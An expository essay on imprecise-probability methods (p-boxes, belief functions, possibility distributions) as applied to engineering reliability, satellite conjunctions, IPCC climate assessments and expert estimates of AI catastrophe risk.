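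The upper and lower curves coincide when an engineer knows the whole distribution. If the engineer knows only the range, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the bottom of the range and the lower curve makes the same jump at the top.

The three rows of the table also form a belief function, in which each probability is the mass on a range of margins. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) shows how to convert each form into the other, although converting a belief function to a p-box can lose information. For example, masses of 0.5 on the ranges 1–3 and 2–4 give the same p-box as masses of 0.5 on 1–4 and 2–3, but only the second pair guarantees at least a 50% chance that the quantity is between 2 and 3.

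Engineers can build a p-box from a few facts. For example, an engineer who knows only that the cracks in a pipe average 2 millimetres in length can conclude that at most a tenth of them are longer than 20 millimetres, since otherwise the average would be higher. Engineers can calculate similar limits using the median, the variance or the knowledge that a distribution has a single peak.

Engineers often know a little more than a range. Suppose the bracket's designer is 60% confident that its strength is between 60 and 65. Expressed as a possibility distribution, this judgement gives strengths below 60 a possibility of 0.4. Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet combine such judgements with probabilities in *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment*. In their hybrid method, the analyst draws a random load, works out the range of results at each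 level of confidence in the strength, and repeats. Failure at a load of 60 has a possibility of 0.4, so its upper probability over the bracket's lifetime is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08.

That figure is for one bracket. If a factory makes 1,000 brackets from the same alloy, the designer might expect at most 80 to fail, but if the alloy is weaker than 60, about 200 will fail. An analyst who needs to know about such shared failures has to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate until the end of the calculation.

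### The Sandia problems

In 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop at which researchers compared their methods on a common set of problems. The simplest was to find what can be said about

*y* = (*a* + *b*)ᵃ

when *a* is between 0.1 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1, with nothing else known about either. The largest value of *y* is 2, when *a* and *b* are both 1. The smallest is about 0.69, when *b* is 0 and *a* is 0.37. Berleant and Zhang (2004), in *Representation and Problem Solving with Distribution Envelope Determination (DEnv)*, warn that checking only the ends of the ranges can mislead. Here it would give a minimum of 0.79.

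An analyst who treats all values as equally likely, and *a* and *b* as independent, gets a much more concentrated answer. About 84% of the probability falls between 0.8 and 1.5, and only 2.5% lies above 1.7, because *y* is that high only when *a* and *b* are both large. If a system failed whenever *y* exceeded 1.7, this analyst would report a 2.5% chance of failure. But the evidence is consistent with any probability of failure from 0 to 1. For example, *a* and *b* could be fixed quantities both equal to 1, in which case failure is certain.

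The harder problems had several equally credible sources for each input. The teams used p-boxes, sets of probability distributions, belief functions and Monte Carlo sampling. Berleant and Zhang found their results consistent with those of the other methods. The answers depended more on how each team interpreted the question than on the arithmetic.

One choice was whether to assume that *a* and *b* are independent. In one problem, three sources gave separate ranges for *a* and four gave ranges for *b*. Berleant and Zhang's table implies that the probability that *y* exceeds 1.5 is at most 1/6 if the inputs are independent, and at most 1/3 if nothing is known about how they are related, since high values of *a* might always occur with high values of *b*. Ferson and Janos Hajagos's contribution, *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers* (2004), also describes how to calculate with p-boxes when the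 dependence is completely unknown.

In another problem, four "equally credible" sources gave ranges for *b* of 0.6 to 0.8, 0.4 to 0.85, 0.2 to 0.9, and 0 to 1. If all four are right, *b* must be between 0.6 and 0.8, and *y* cannot be below 0.96. Berleant and Zhang instead gave each source a probability of 1/4, and found that *y* could be below 0.85 with a probability of up to 0.5. Both readings are reasonable, and the problem's wording doesn't settle which one is correct.

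Treating sources as equally credible also leaves open whether any of them is right. With three sources for *a* and four for *b*, giving each source a credibility of 1/4 would leave 1/4 for values of *a* not given by any source. Berleant and Zhang point out that if those values could be as high as 1,000, the upper limit on *y* would rise from 2 to 1,001 to the power of 1,000, a number with about 3,000 digits. They avoided this by keeping *a* within the range in the original problem, but an engineer working on a real problem may not have such a range.

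In *An exploration of alternative approaches to the representation of uncertainty*, Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson (2003) apply probability theory, belief functions, possibility theory and interval analysis to the same information. The results look very different, and the researchers warn that anyone who interprets a result without considering the theory behind it may make a bad decision.

### Satellites that look safer when tracking gets worse

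Satellite operators have to decide whether to move a satellite when it is about to pass close to another object. They calculate the probability of a collision from the estimated distance between the two at their closest approach and the size of the tracking errors. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that this probability can fall as the tracking data get worse, an effect known as probability dilution.

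Suppose the radii of the two objects add up to 5 metres and the estimated miss distance is 25 metres. If the tracking error (one standard deviation in each direction) is 8 metres, the probability of collision is about 0.2%. If the error is 17.5 metres, the probability rises to 1.5%, which makes sense because the estimate is less reliable. But it falls to 0.12% when the error is 100 metres, and to 0.002% when the error is 800 metres, because the probability is spread over such a large area that very little of it falls within the 5-metre radius where the objects would collide.

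Even an estimate of a direct hit cannot produce a high probability when tracking is poor. If *R* is the combined radius and *S* is the error, the highest probability the calculation can give is

1 − exp(−*R*² / 2*S*²).

When the error in two satellites' estimated positions is ten times their combined radius, the calculated probability of collision cannot exceed 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety regardless of the data. Balch and colleagues add that errors of hundreds of metres are normal, so this case is not unusual.

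The effect would be reasonable if the uncertainty were aleatory. If two satellites were on a collision course and one fired a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a miss more likely. Poor tracking, however, adds error only to the estimates and doesn't change the satellites' paths.

Some operators compensate by reacting to very small probabilities. NASA's CARA group treats a conjunction as high risk if the computed probability exceeds 0.00044. Balch and colleagues calculate that for objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, this threshold detects 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error is 50 metres and 65% when it is 100 metres. With errors above about 170 metres, it detects none, because the computed probability cannot reach the threshold.

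### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. An analyst with poor data has little reason to believe that a collision will happen, but additivity then forces a strong belief that it won't. Their theorem applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a false statement that the method will almost always give at least that much confidence.

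The proof uses only a very small region around the truth. Suppose a rod is 37.20 millimetres long and an instrument measures it with a standard error of 1 millimetre. If the analyst's distribution is a bell curve centred on the measurement, the range from 37.19 to 37.21 millimetres never gets more than about 0.8% of the probability. The false statement that the length lies outside that range therefore always gets more than 99%.

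Nobody may ever ask about some of the statements that false confidence affects, and Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether it affects one that matters. It does in the satellite case, because "the satellites will not collide" leaves out a small region.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the standard calculation is misleading but solve the problem without giving up additivity. They build a distribution directly for the distance between the satellites instead of deriving it from distributions for each coordinate. They simulated 100,000 sets of data at each of several error sizes, for satellites barely on course to collide. Their method assigned more than 95% confidence to safety in only 5% of the data sets, whereas the standard method did so increasingly often as the error grew.

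This is a good solution for a single question chosen beforehand, but their distribution is guaranteed only for statements about intervals of distance, so an engineer with a different question has to construct a different distribution. Cunen and colleagues also defend experienced operators, who use a high computed probability to identify dangerous encounters but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

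A Bayesian can reply that the small probabilities may be correct as frequencies. If the true distances are spread evenly over a wide area, only about 0.5% of encounters with an error of 50 metres and an estimated direct hit end in a collision. The false confidence argument addresses a different question, which is how often the operator will notice when satellites are going to collide. The Bayesian answer needs a prior for where satellites usually are. Operators can check that prior against thousands of past encounters, so the Bayesian reply is stronger for satellites than for an event with no record.

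### What Martin's possibilities guarantee

The statistician Ryan Martin, who co-authored the theorem, uses possibilities to keep the guarantee for every statement. The possibility of a candidate value for the unknown quantity is how often data generated by that value would fit it at least as badly as the actual data do.

For the satellites, the possibility of any candidate position is exp(−*d*² / 2*S*²), where *d* is its distance from the estimated position. The possibility of a collision is the highest value inside the collision circle. If *D* is the estimated miss distance and is greater than *R*, the nearest point of the circle is *D* − *R* away, so

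Π(collision) = exp(−(*D* − *R*)² / 2*S*²).

| Tracking error | Probability of collision | Possibility of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 17.5 m | 0.015 | 0.52 |
| 100 m | 0.0012 | 0.98 |
| 800 m | 0.00002 | over 0.99 |

As the data get worse, the possibility of a collision rises towards 1, and the necessity of safety (1 minus that possibility) falls from 0.96 to nearly 0. The necessity of a collision is 0 in every row, so the method doesn't support a belief in a collision either.

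The guarantee follows from how the possibilities are defined. The true value gets a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of data sets. A false statement excludes the true value, so it can reach a necessity of 0.95 only if the true value has a possibility of 0.05 or less. The method therefore gives that much support to a false statement in at most 5% of data sets, and the same reasoning applies at any other level. Martin presents this as a way to keep reliability by no longer requiring the output to be a probability.

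Balch and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule for satellites. The operator draws a region around the estimated position, sized to contain the true position 95% of the time, and moves the satellite if the region overlaps the collision circle. With equal errors in both directions, the region is a circle of radius 2.45*S*. If a collision is coming, an operator who follows the rule will fail to move the satellite at most 5% of the time.

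The guarantee limits missed collisions but not false alarms. At an error of 800 metres, the operator would have to move the satellite whenever the estimated miss distance was less than about 2 kilometres, and nearly all of these manoeuvres would waste fuel. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst has the right model of the tracking errors, and Balch and colleagues acknowledge that real errors come partly from the model of the satellites' motion.

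### Why nuclear and space analysts kept distributions

Probabilistic risk assessment developed in the nuclear industry in the 1970s, and researchers have begun to adapt it to AI. Analysts break an accident into component failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 represented uncertain failure rates with lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Nuclear and space agencies have mostly continued to use probability distributions, even for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

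In 2001 the US nuclear weapons laboratories began developing a process for using risk assessment to certify that the country's weapons are safe and reliable. In *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*, Helton and Johnson discuss how such a process could represent epistemic uncertainty. They identify intervals and probability as the most widely used options and describe a long dispute about the others. Some researchers consider belief functions and possibility theory essential when information is limited, while others accept only probability.

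Probabilistic methods also predominate in risk management generally. Kutej and Rass, whose searches found about 370 publications, attribute this to the methods' quantitative rigour. They find little practical guidance for choosing a method, and note that analysts often don't explain their choice. An analyst trained in Monte Carlo simulation therefore has little reason to switch.

The extra programming and computation is another reason. Berleant and Zhang's software could not handle the four uncertain inputs of a Sandia problem about a vibrating spring, so they wrote a separate program for it. Dividing each of four inputs into 10 ranges gives 10,000 combinations, and the analyst has to find the smallest and largest result for each. A Monte Carlo simulation needs only one run of the model per draw. *Probability and possibility based representations of uncertainty in fault tree analysis* compares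 the computing effort of probabilistic, possibilistic and hybrid methods and concludes that the possibilistic ones need more research before risk analysts can use them in practice.

Bounds can also become too wide to use. Suppose an accident requires five independent component failures, and engineers know the probability of each only to within a factor of 10. Multiplying the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together gives a range that spans a factor of 100,000. If they instead describe each probability with a lognormal distribution that has 90% of its weight within the tenfold range, the middle 90% of the result spans a factor of only about 170, because high values for some components tend to offset low values for others.

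The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the five estimates are independent. If one overconfident engineer made all five, the errors would go in the same direction and the lognormal calculation would also give a factor of about 100,000. The wide bounds are therefore not always a fault of the method, but they give little help to a regulator who has to approve or reject a reactor. *Methods for representing uncertainty* (Zio and Pedroni, 2013) judges the competing frameworks by how well they inform such decisions. Berleant and Zhang likewise expected that widespread use of their methods would depend on finding a way to base decisions on bounds.

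Nuclear practice is weaker evidence against bounds than it may seem, because many of the distributions in a reactor model are based on data. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Some engineers have continued to use p-boxes where data are scarcer. For example, Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) used them in a later Sandia challenge, with distributions for random variation and ranges for most of what they didn't know.

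### Grading the knowledge behind a number

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has promoted the simpler alternative of reporting a probability with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that grades this knowledge as weak, moderate or strong. Under criteria that Aven and Roger Flage published in 2009, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree and people understand the phenomenon well. A serious failure on any of these criteria can make it weak.

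The grade describes the available knowledge, not the quality of the analyst's work, so a careful assessment based on scarce data should still be graded "weak". It can accompany a range as well as a single probability. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus that people find probabilities more informative and trustworthy with such a grade than with other descriptions of uncertainty. The approach is also easy to adopt, since an agency can keep its existing models and add the grades to its reports.

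However, no formula combines the grade with the probability. Suppose a satellite operator has fuel for only one manoeuvre and faces two encounters. One has a collision probability of 0.002 based on good tracking, and the other has 0.0012 based on poor tracking. If the second estimate is graded "weak", the operator knows not to take the lower figure at face value, but still has to decide which satellite to move.

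## Use in climate assessment

Climate scientists routinely report both a probability and a grade for the knowledge behind it, much as Aven recommends for engineers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for 195 governments, has a scale for each. Some researchers have also applied belief functions, probability intervals and possibility distributions to the climate.

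### Likelihood and confidence

The likelihood scale assigns fixed probability ranges to ordinary words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Each row gives a lower and an upper probability. An author who calls something "likely" commits to a probability of at least 66% and doesn't rule out 95%.

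The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes this vocabulary as highly specialised.

A single finding can have both a likelihood and a confidence rating. In its Fifth Assessment of 2013, the IPCC projected with medium confidence that the sea would "likely" rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. About 90% of the model projections fell in that range, but the IPCC committed to a probability of only 66% because the models might share errors. This resembles the discounting of an unreliable source in Dempster–Shafer theory, since the IPCC did not assign the remaining probability to any particular height outside the range.

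The scales come from a 2010 guidance note. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics complained that authors applied the note inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop on assessment methods still cited the 2010 note, although one aim of the workshop was to strengthen uncertainty assessments.

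The Seventh Assessment therefore appears to be using the old scales. Experts could comment on the first draft of its physical science volume from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026). Later in October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

### How readers understand the terms

In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. They showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability was meant. The answers were too close to 50%. Readers took "very likely" to mean less than the IPCC's 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than its 10%. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought the answers closer to the IPCC's definitions. The researchers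 later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

This matters most for rare catastrophes. A reader who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 10% has multiplied the IPCC's upper bound by ten.

IPCC authors don't always follow the definitions either. Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed authors from several disciplines for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*. Those surveyed gave a likelihood term a wider probability range when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". They were treating the two scales as one, which is understandable because the guidance gives no rule for combining them.

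### Confidence levels as nested sets

The philosophers Richard Bradley (not the Seamus Bradley of earlier sections), Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed such a rule in 2017. They interpret each confidence level as a credal set. The sets are nested, with larger sets for higher confidence, because people can be more confident in a weaker claim.

For example, the Fifth Assessment stated with high confidence that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C. The high-confidence set therefore contains the distributions that give the range of 1.5–4.5°C a probability of at least 66%, which allows a probability of up to 34% for values above 6°C. The medium-confidence set keeps only those distributions that also give values above 6°C a probability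 of 10% or less.

A decision-maker then chooses a confidence level based on the stakes. A town planning a coastal footpath might accept medium confidence and use the 10% figure, while the designers of a nuclear power station might require high confidence and allow for 34%.

This gives confidence levels a definite role in decisions and avoids using one credal set for every purpose. However, someone has to decide how much confidence each kind of decision requires, and climate science can't settle that. The proposal also needs several statements about the same quantity at different confidence levels, which IPCC authors don't usually provide.

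### Ice sheets in the Sixth Assessment

The collapse of an ice sheet is the closest thing in climate science to an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody has observed one. In its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. This range covered only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence, so it left out, for example, the possible collapse of tall Antarctic ice cliffs under their own weight. The IPCC added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

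They also described a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. In it, floating ice shelves break up early, the Antarctic ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected. Together these changes could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

A storyline is useful for testing whether a flood defence would survive and for deciding which warning signs to monitor. It is of little help in deciding how much to spend on the defence.

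The low-confidence range is also easy to misread. "Low confidence" describes how well scientists understand the additional processes, not the chance that the true rise lies within the range. Because this range contains the likely range, the true rise is at least as likely to fall within it. In Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's proposal, the wider range would get the higher confidence level.

### Sea level as a possibility distribution

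In *Bounding probabilistic sea-level projections within the framework of the possibility theory*, Le Cozannet, Manceau and Rohmer (2017) used a possibility distribution to combine the IPCC's likely range of sea-level rise with a physical limit, for the Fifth Assessment's high-emissions scenario. They gave every rise from 0.52 to 0.98 metres a possibility of 1. The IPCC left up to a third of the probability for values outside this range, so they gave those values, between a minimum and a maximum rise, a possibility of 0.33.

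The minimum was 0.15 metres. *Corrigendum to the minimum bounds for future sea-level rise* corrected the justification for that figure but did not change the conclusions. The maximum was harder to set because the literature supported values of 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. Le Cozannet and colleagues made one distribution for each value and averaged them with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, to reflect how much support each value had.

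A rise between 1.5 and 2 metres is possible only under the two higher ceilings, whose weights total 0.5, so its possibility is 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17. A rise of more than 2 metres is possible only under the highest ceiling, so its possibility is 0.033. The researchers compared these bounds with the probabilities in three published distributions that also agreed with the IPCC's range.

| Rise by 2100 | Published distributions | Possibility distribution | With weights of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 |
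|---|---|---|---|
| over 1 m | 3.1–18% | 0–33% | 0–33% |
| over 1.5 m | 0–1.3% | 0–17% | 0–6.6% |
| over 2 m | 0–0.26% | 0–3.3% | 0–0.33% |

Le Cozannet and colleagues conclude that studies of coastal damage had explored only a small and rather optimistic part of what the IPCC's statement allows. They suspect that scientists censored themselves. The table shows that the low probabilities in the published distributions came partly from the choice of curve, but not that they are too low. The upper bounds describe the most extreme distributions that fit the constraints, and nobody has argued that those are correct.

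The upper bounds also depend on the weights. Reducing the weight of the 5-metre ceiling from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound for a rise over 2 metres tenfold, to nearly the highest published figure. An assessor who did not weight the ceilings and kept the highest possibility for each rise would get an upper bound of 33%. The 3.3% bound therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how seriously to take a few studies of fast ice loss.

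A possibility distribution gives at most one informative bound on the probability of any event. Here the lower probability of exceeding 1 metre is 0, although the published distributions all put the probability above 3%.

The same kind of distribution can be one input to a larger calculation. *Addressing ambiguity in probabilistic assessments of future coastal flooding using possibility distributions* combines possibilities for sea level with probabilities for other inputs, as engineers do in the hybrid method.

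### Belief functions for climate sensitivity

Kriegler and Held (2003), of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, applied belief functions to global warming in *Climate Projections for the 21st Century Using Random Sets*. They started with published probability distributions for climate sensitivity that disagreed with one another, drew a p-box around them, and converted it into masses on ranges of sensitivity.

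The bounds were so wide that the probability of sensitivity falling within the IPCC's range at the time, 1.5–4.5°C, could be anything from 0 to 1. The upper probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C was 0.75. Even these bounds required a decision about extreme values, because one study had included sensitivities of up to 22°C. Kriegler and Held treated all values above 10°C as 10°C.

They then put the masses into a simple climate model with seven other uncertain inputs, including the cooling effect of air pollution and the future growth of emissions. For every combination of input ranges, a computer searched for the lowest and highest warming the model could produce. The mass on each resulting warming range was the product of the masses on the input ranges.

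The probability that warming between 1860 and 2100 would fall within the IPCC's range of 1.8 to 6.6°C again had bounds of 0 and 1. The upper probability was 0.95 for warming below that range and 0.965 for warming above it. These bounds would not help anyone choose a policy.

Part of the width came from treating the inputs as independent. Sulphate particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The more they cooled it during the twentieth century, the more sensitive the climate must be to carbon dioxide to have warmed as much as it did. Multiplying the masses kept combinations such as weak cooling with high sensitivity, which would have produced more warming than thermometers recorded. Kriegler and Held recognised this problem and pursued the approach in *Utilizing belief functions for the estimation of future climate change* (2005).

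Kriegler's doctoral thesis, *Imprecise Probability Analysis for Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2005), used the twentieth-century temperature record to narrow the bounds on climate sensitivity. The result depended on the updating rule. Dempster's rule almost ruled out a sensitivity below 1.5°C and put the upper 95% limit at about 6.9°C, in broad agreement with earlier studies. The generalized Bayes rule, applied to the same starting beliefs and data, gave no meaningful bounds.

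Kriegler attributes this failure mainly to using a belief function for the starting beliefs, and concludes that belief functions are sensible there only if a stricter updating rule can be justified. This reservation is serious because Dempster's rule can give an answer that goes beyond what the credal set implies, as it did for the prisoner Art. Agreement with earlier studies is weak support when those studies used some of the same temperature data.

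With Dempster's rule, the method did give Kriegler useful bounds on the probability of keeping warming within 2°C if the world stabilised carbon dioxide at various concentrations, in parts per million (ppm).

| Carbon dioxide level | Probability of staying within 2°C |
|---|---|
| 400 ppm | 0.30–0.97 |
| 450 ppm | 0.03–0.57 |
| 550 ppm | 0–0.02 |
| 650 ppm | 0 |

The bounds for 400 ppm, which the atmosphere passed about ten years later, are extremely wide. But a government that wanted to stay within 2°C could see that 550 ppm would almost certainly be too high, whatever rule it used to make decisions from bounds.

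Kriegler combined estimates for physical quantities, but belief functions can also combine the opinions of experts who disagree. *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) combines opinions on climate sensitivity collected from 16 experts in 1995. Ha-Duong sorted the experts into schools of thought. The rule for combining opinions within a school did not treat colleagues as independent, so repeated opinions could not create false certainty. The rule for combining the schools assumed only that at least one of them was right.

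The number of experts who hold a view matters much less in this method than in an average. This protects minority theories, but the analyst has to draw the boundaries between schools, and treating an isolated outlier as a school widens the resulting range.

### Asking experts about five tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change in temperature causes a large change in part of the climate. In the early 2000s, data on tipping points were scarce and models were poor, so for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked experts for probability intervals. Fifty-two experts completed a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006, but nine of them declined to give any probabilities.

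The five main events were a near-total shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the loss of most of Greenland's ice, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions. For each of three warming paths up to the year 2200, the experts considered whether each event would start or become inevitable, since an ice sheet can take many centuries to disappear.

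In the questionnaire, experts first said whether the event was more likely to happen or not, then crossed out verbal probability terms that did not fit their opinion, and finally gave a lower and an upper probability. The software checked the answers for consistency, and experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

A third of the intervals covered at least half the range from 0 to 1. Experts set the lower bound at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. Kriegler and colleagues see this option as an advantage, because asking about a disaster can make people think it more likely, and an expert limited to a single number may feel pressure to name one above zero. With an interval, an expert can express both concern and doubt.

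The researchers combined the answers by averaging the lower and upper probabilities separately, using only the experts who rated their own knowledge of an event most highly. They had no good basis for trusting some of these experts more than others, but they also doubted that equal weights express ignorance. In their most cautious version, they let each expert's weight range from zero to twice an equal share and used the weights that gave the widest interval.

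Suppose four experts give lower probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the average is 0.25. The cautious version puts all the weight on the two lowest figures, which average 0.05.

The researchers then bounded the probability that at least one of the five events would occur. That probability depends on how the events are related. If two events each have a probability of 0.2, the probability of at least one is 0.36 when they are independent but 0.2 when they always occur together. The researchers had therefore asked how much each event would raise or lower the probability of the others, and they included the answers in the calculation.

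| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower probability, equal weights | Lower probability, cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper probability was 0.86 for low warming with equal weights and about 1 in every other case, so the study put almost no upper limit on the risk. The lower bounds were still informative. In an influential economic model, the probability of a catastrophic loss of income was only 0.012 at 2.5°C of warming and 0.068 at 6°C. The comparison with the lower bounds is rough, because nobody knows how much income a tipping point would destroy, but it challenged the assumption that such events were very unlikely.

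The figure of 0.16 is less cautious than it looks because it is an average across experts. If the credal set instead included every expert's distributions, the lower probability of an event would be 0 whenever even one expert gave it a lower probability of 0. Kriegler and colleagues preferred averaging partly because it was the method least sensitive to outliers, but the result summarises expert opinion and is not a limit imposed by the evidence.

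Participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may have been more willing to take part, but the wide scatter of answers suggests that the participants did not all think alike. An earlier study that interviewed 12 scientists about the Atlantic circulation produced similar ranges, though five of the 12 also took part in the new study.

### Should scientists give probabilities at all?

Some philosophers think climate scientists should usually say what is possible and leave out probabilities. Gregor Betz argues that a collection of climate models is not a random sample, so the share of models that predict an outcome is not its probability. A model can still show that an outcome is consistent with what scientists know.

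Betz divides outcomes into those shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, those ruled out, and those still unresolved. A planner who considers only the outcomes that models have produced will miss the unresolved ones, which may include the worst. In 2010, for example, a very rapid collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs would have been unresolved.

Joel Katzav reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that because climate models contain simplifications known to be false, their success in matching past temperatures is poor evidence that their projections are probably right. In 2021 Katzav and several colleagues argued that existing theory and evidence essentially rule out representing uncertainty about future climate with probability distributions. They considered imprecise probabilities as a substitute but preferred to state possibilities.

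The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the opposing argument in 2001, that planners cannot avoid weighting scenarios by likelihood. The IPCC had published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely each was, and he warned that users would supply their own probabilities with less knowledge than the scenario authors had. A user who gave every scenario the same probability would also face the partition problem.

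Opponents also object that possibility alone rules out too little. If a rise of 5 metres by 2100 is possible, a coastal city can hardly build for it everywhere, and knowing that 1 metre is also possible doesn't help the city choose which rise to build for. In the sea-level study, for example, the upper bound on the probability of a rise over 2 metres was useful only because the researchers had weighted the ceilings.

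Betz and Katzav are persuasive about what models can support, but Schneider seems right that a planner needs some way to treat 1 metre of sea-level rise differently from 5. A ranking of possibilities, or a bound such as "at most 10%", may be enough, and scientists can often defend either with weaker assumptions than a full probability distribution requires. Where they can't support even a bound, it is more honest to describe a storyline without giving a number.

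### What narrowed the bounds

The useful results relied on physics. Scientists who disagreed about climate sensitivity still agreed that the planet warms when it absorbs more energy than it radiates, and that the ocean delays this warming by storing heat. Kriegler could therefore put very different estimates into the same model. But for AI catastrophe, experts disagree even about how one would happen.

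Physical limits also helped. Ice can melt or slide into the ocean only so fast, so even the highest ceiling in the sea-level study was 5 metres. Scientists disagreed about the maximum speed, but they could base their arguments on glacier measurements and evidence from past warm periods.

Observations then narrowed the bounds on climate sensitivity. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) describes several lines of evidence, including past climates, the physics of processes such as cloud formation, and recent measurements of temperature and of energy at the top of the atmosphere. Errors in one line need not affect the others. Between its Fifth and Sixth Assessments, the IPCC narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, after more than three decades of little change.

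## Belief functions applied to expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Climate scientists narrowed their bounds with physics and measurements, but anyone assessing AI catastrophe has to rely mainly on expert opinion. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn proposed using belief functions to collect and combine such opinions.

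### Two more questions for experts

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also to ask how certain they are that it will occur and how certain they are that it will not. For the two added questions, policymakers could instead ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

The answers form a confidence triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, and I is ignorance, equal to 1 − C − N. These are the three masses of a belief function for a yes/no question, so the belief in catastrophe is C and its plausibility is C + I. The running example is [0.02, 0.58, 0.40].

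An analyst who has only an expert's probability must guess the triplet. If the expert says 20%, the other 80% might be entirely ignorance, which gives [0.2, 0, 0.8], or entirely belief that no catastrophe will occur, which gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst can also discount an unreliable expert's estimate. At 30% reliability, the second triplet becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.70].

Lohn offers two wordings for each question, and they can produce different answers. Suppose an expert rates the evidence for catastrophe at 0.6 and the evidence against it at 0.7. These ratings can't be C and N because they add up to 1.3. If the analyst treats them as reports from two conflicting witnesses, Dempster's rule gives [0.31, 0.48, 0.21] and Yager's gives [0.18, 0.28, 0.54]. An expert who instead says how certain they are has already weighed the two sides by a method nobody else can see. A questionnaire therefore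 has to use one wording throughout.

### Combining two experts

In the main example in Lohn's brief, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. Lohn combines their estimates under three assumptions about the rest of their confidence.

| The rest is | Triplets | Rule | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80] | Either | 0.32 to 1 |
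| Certainty in no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0] | Dempster | 0.042 to 0.042 |
| Certainty in no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0] | Yager | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Mixed, at 30% reliability | [0.045, 0.255, 0.70] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.70] | Dempster | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Mixed, at 30% reliability | [0.045, 0.255, 0.70] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.70] | Yager | 0.08 to 0.59 |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 supports catastrophe.

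If one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe, another assigns 0.20, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with mass 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with mass 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.03 by the other 0.71, which gives catastrophe a belief of 0.042. Yager's rule adds the 0.29 to ignorance, which gives catastrophe a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

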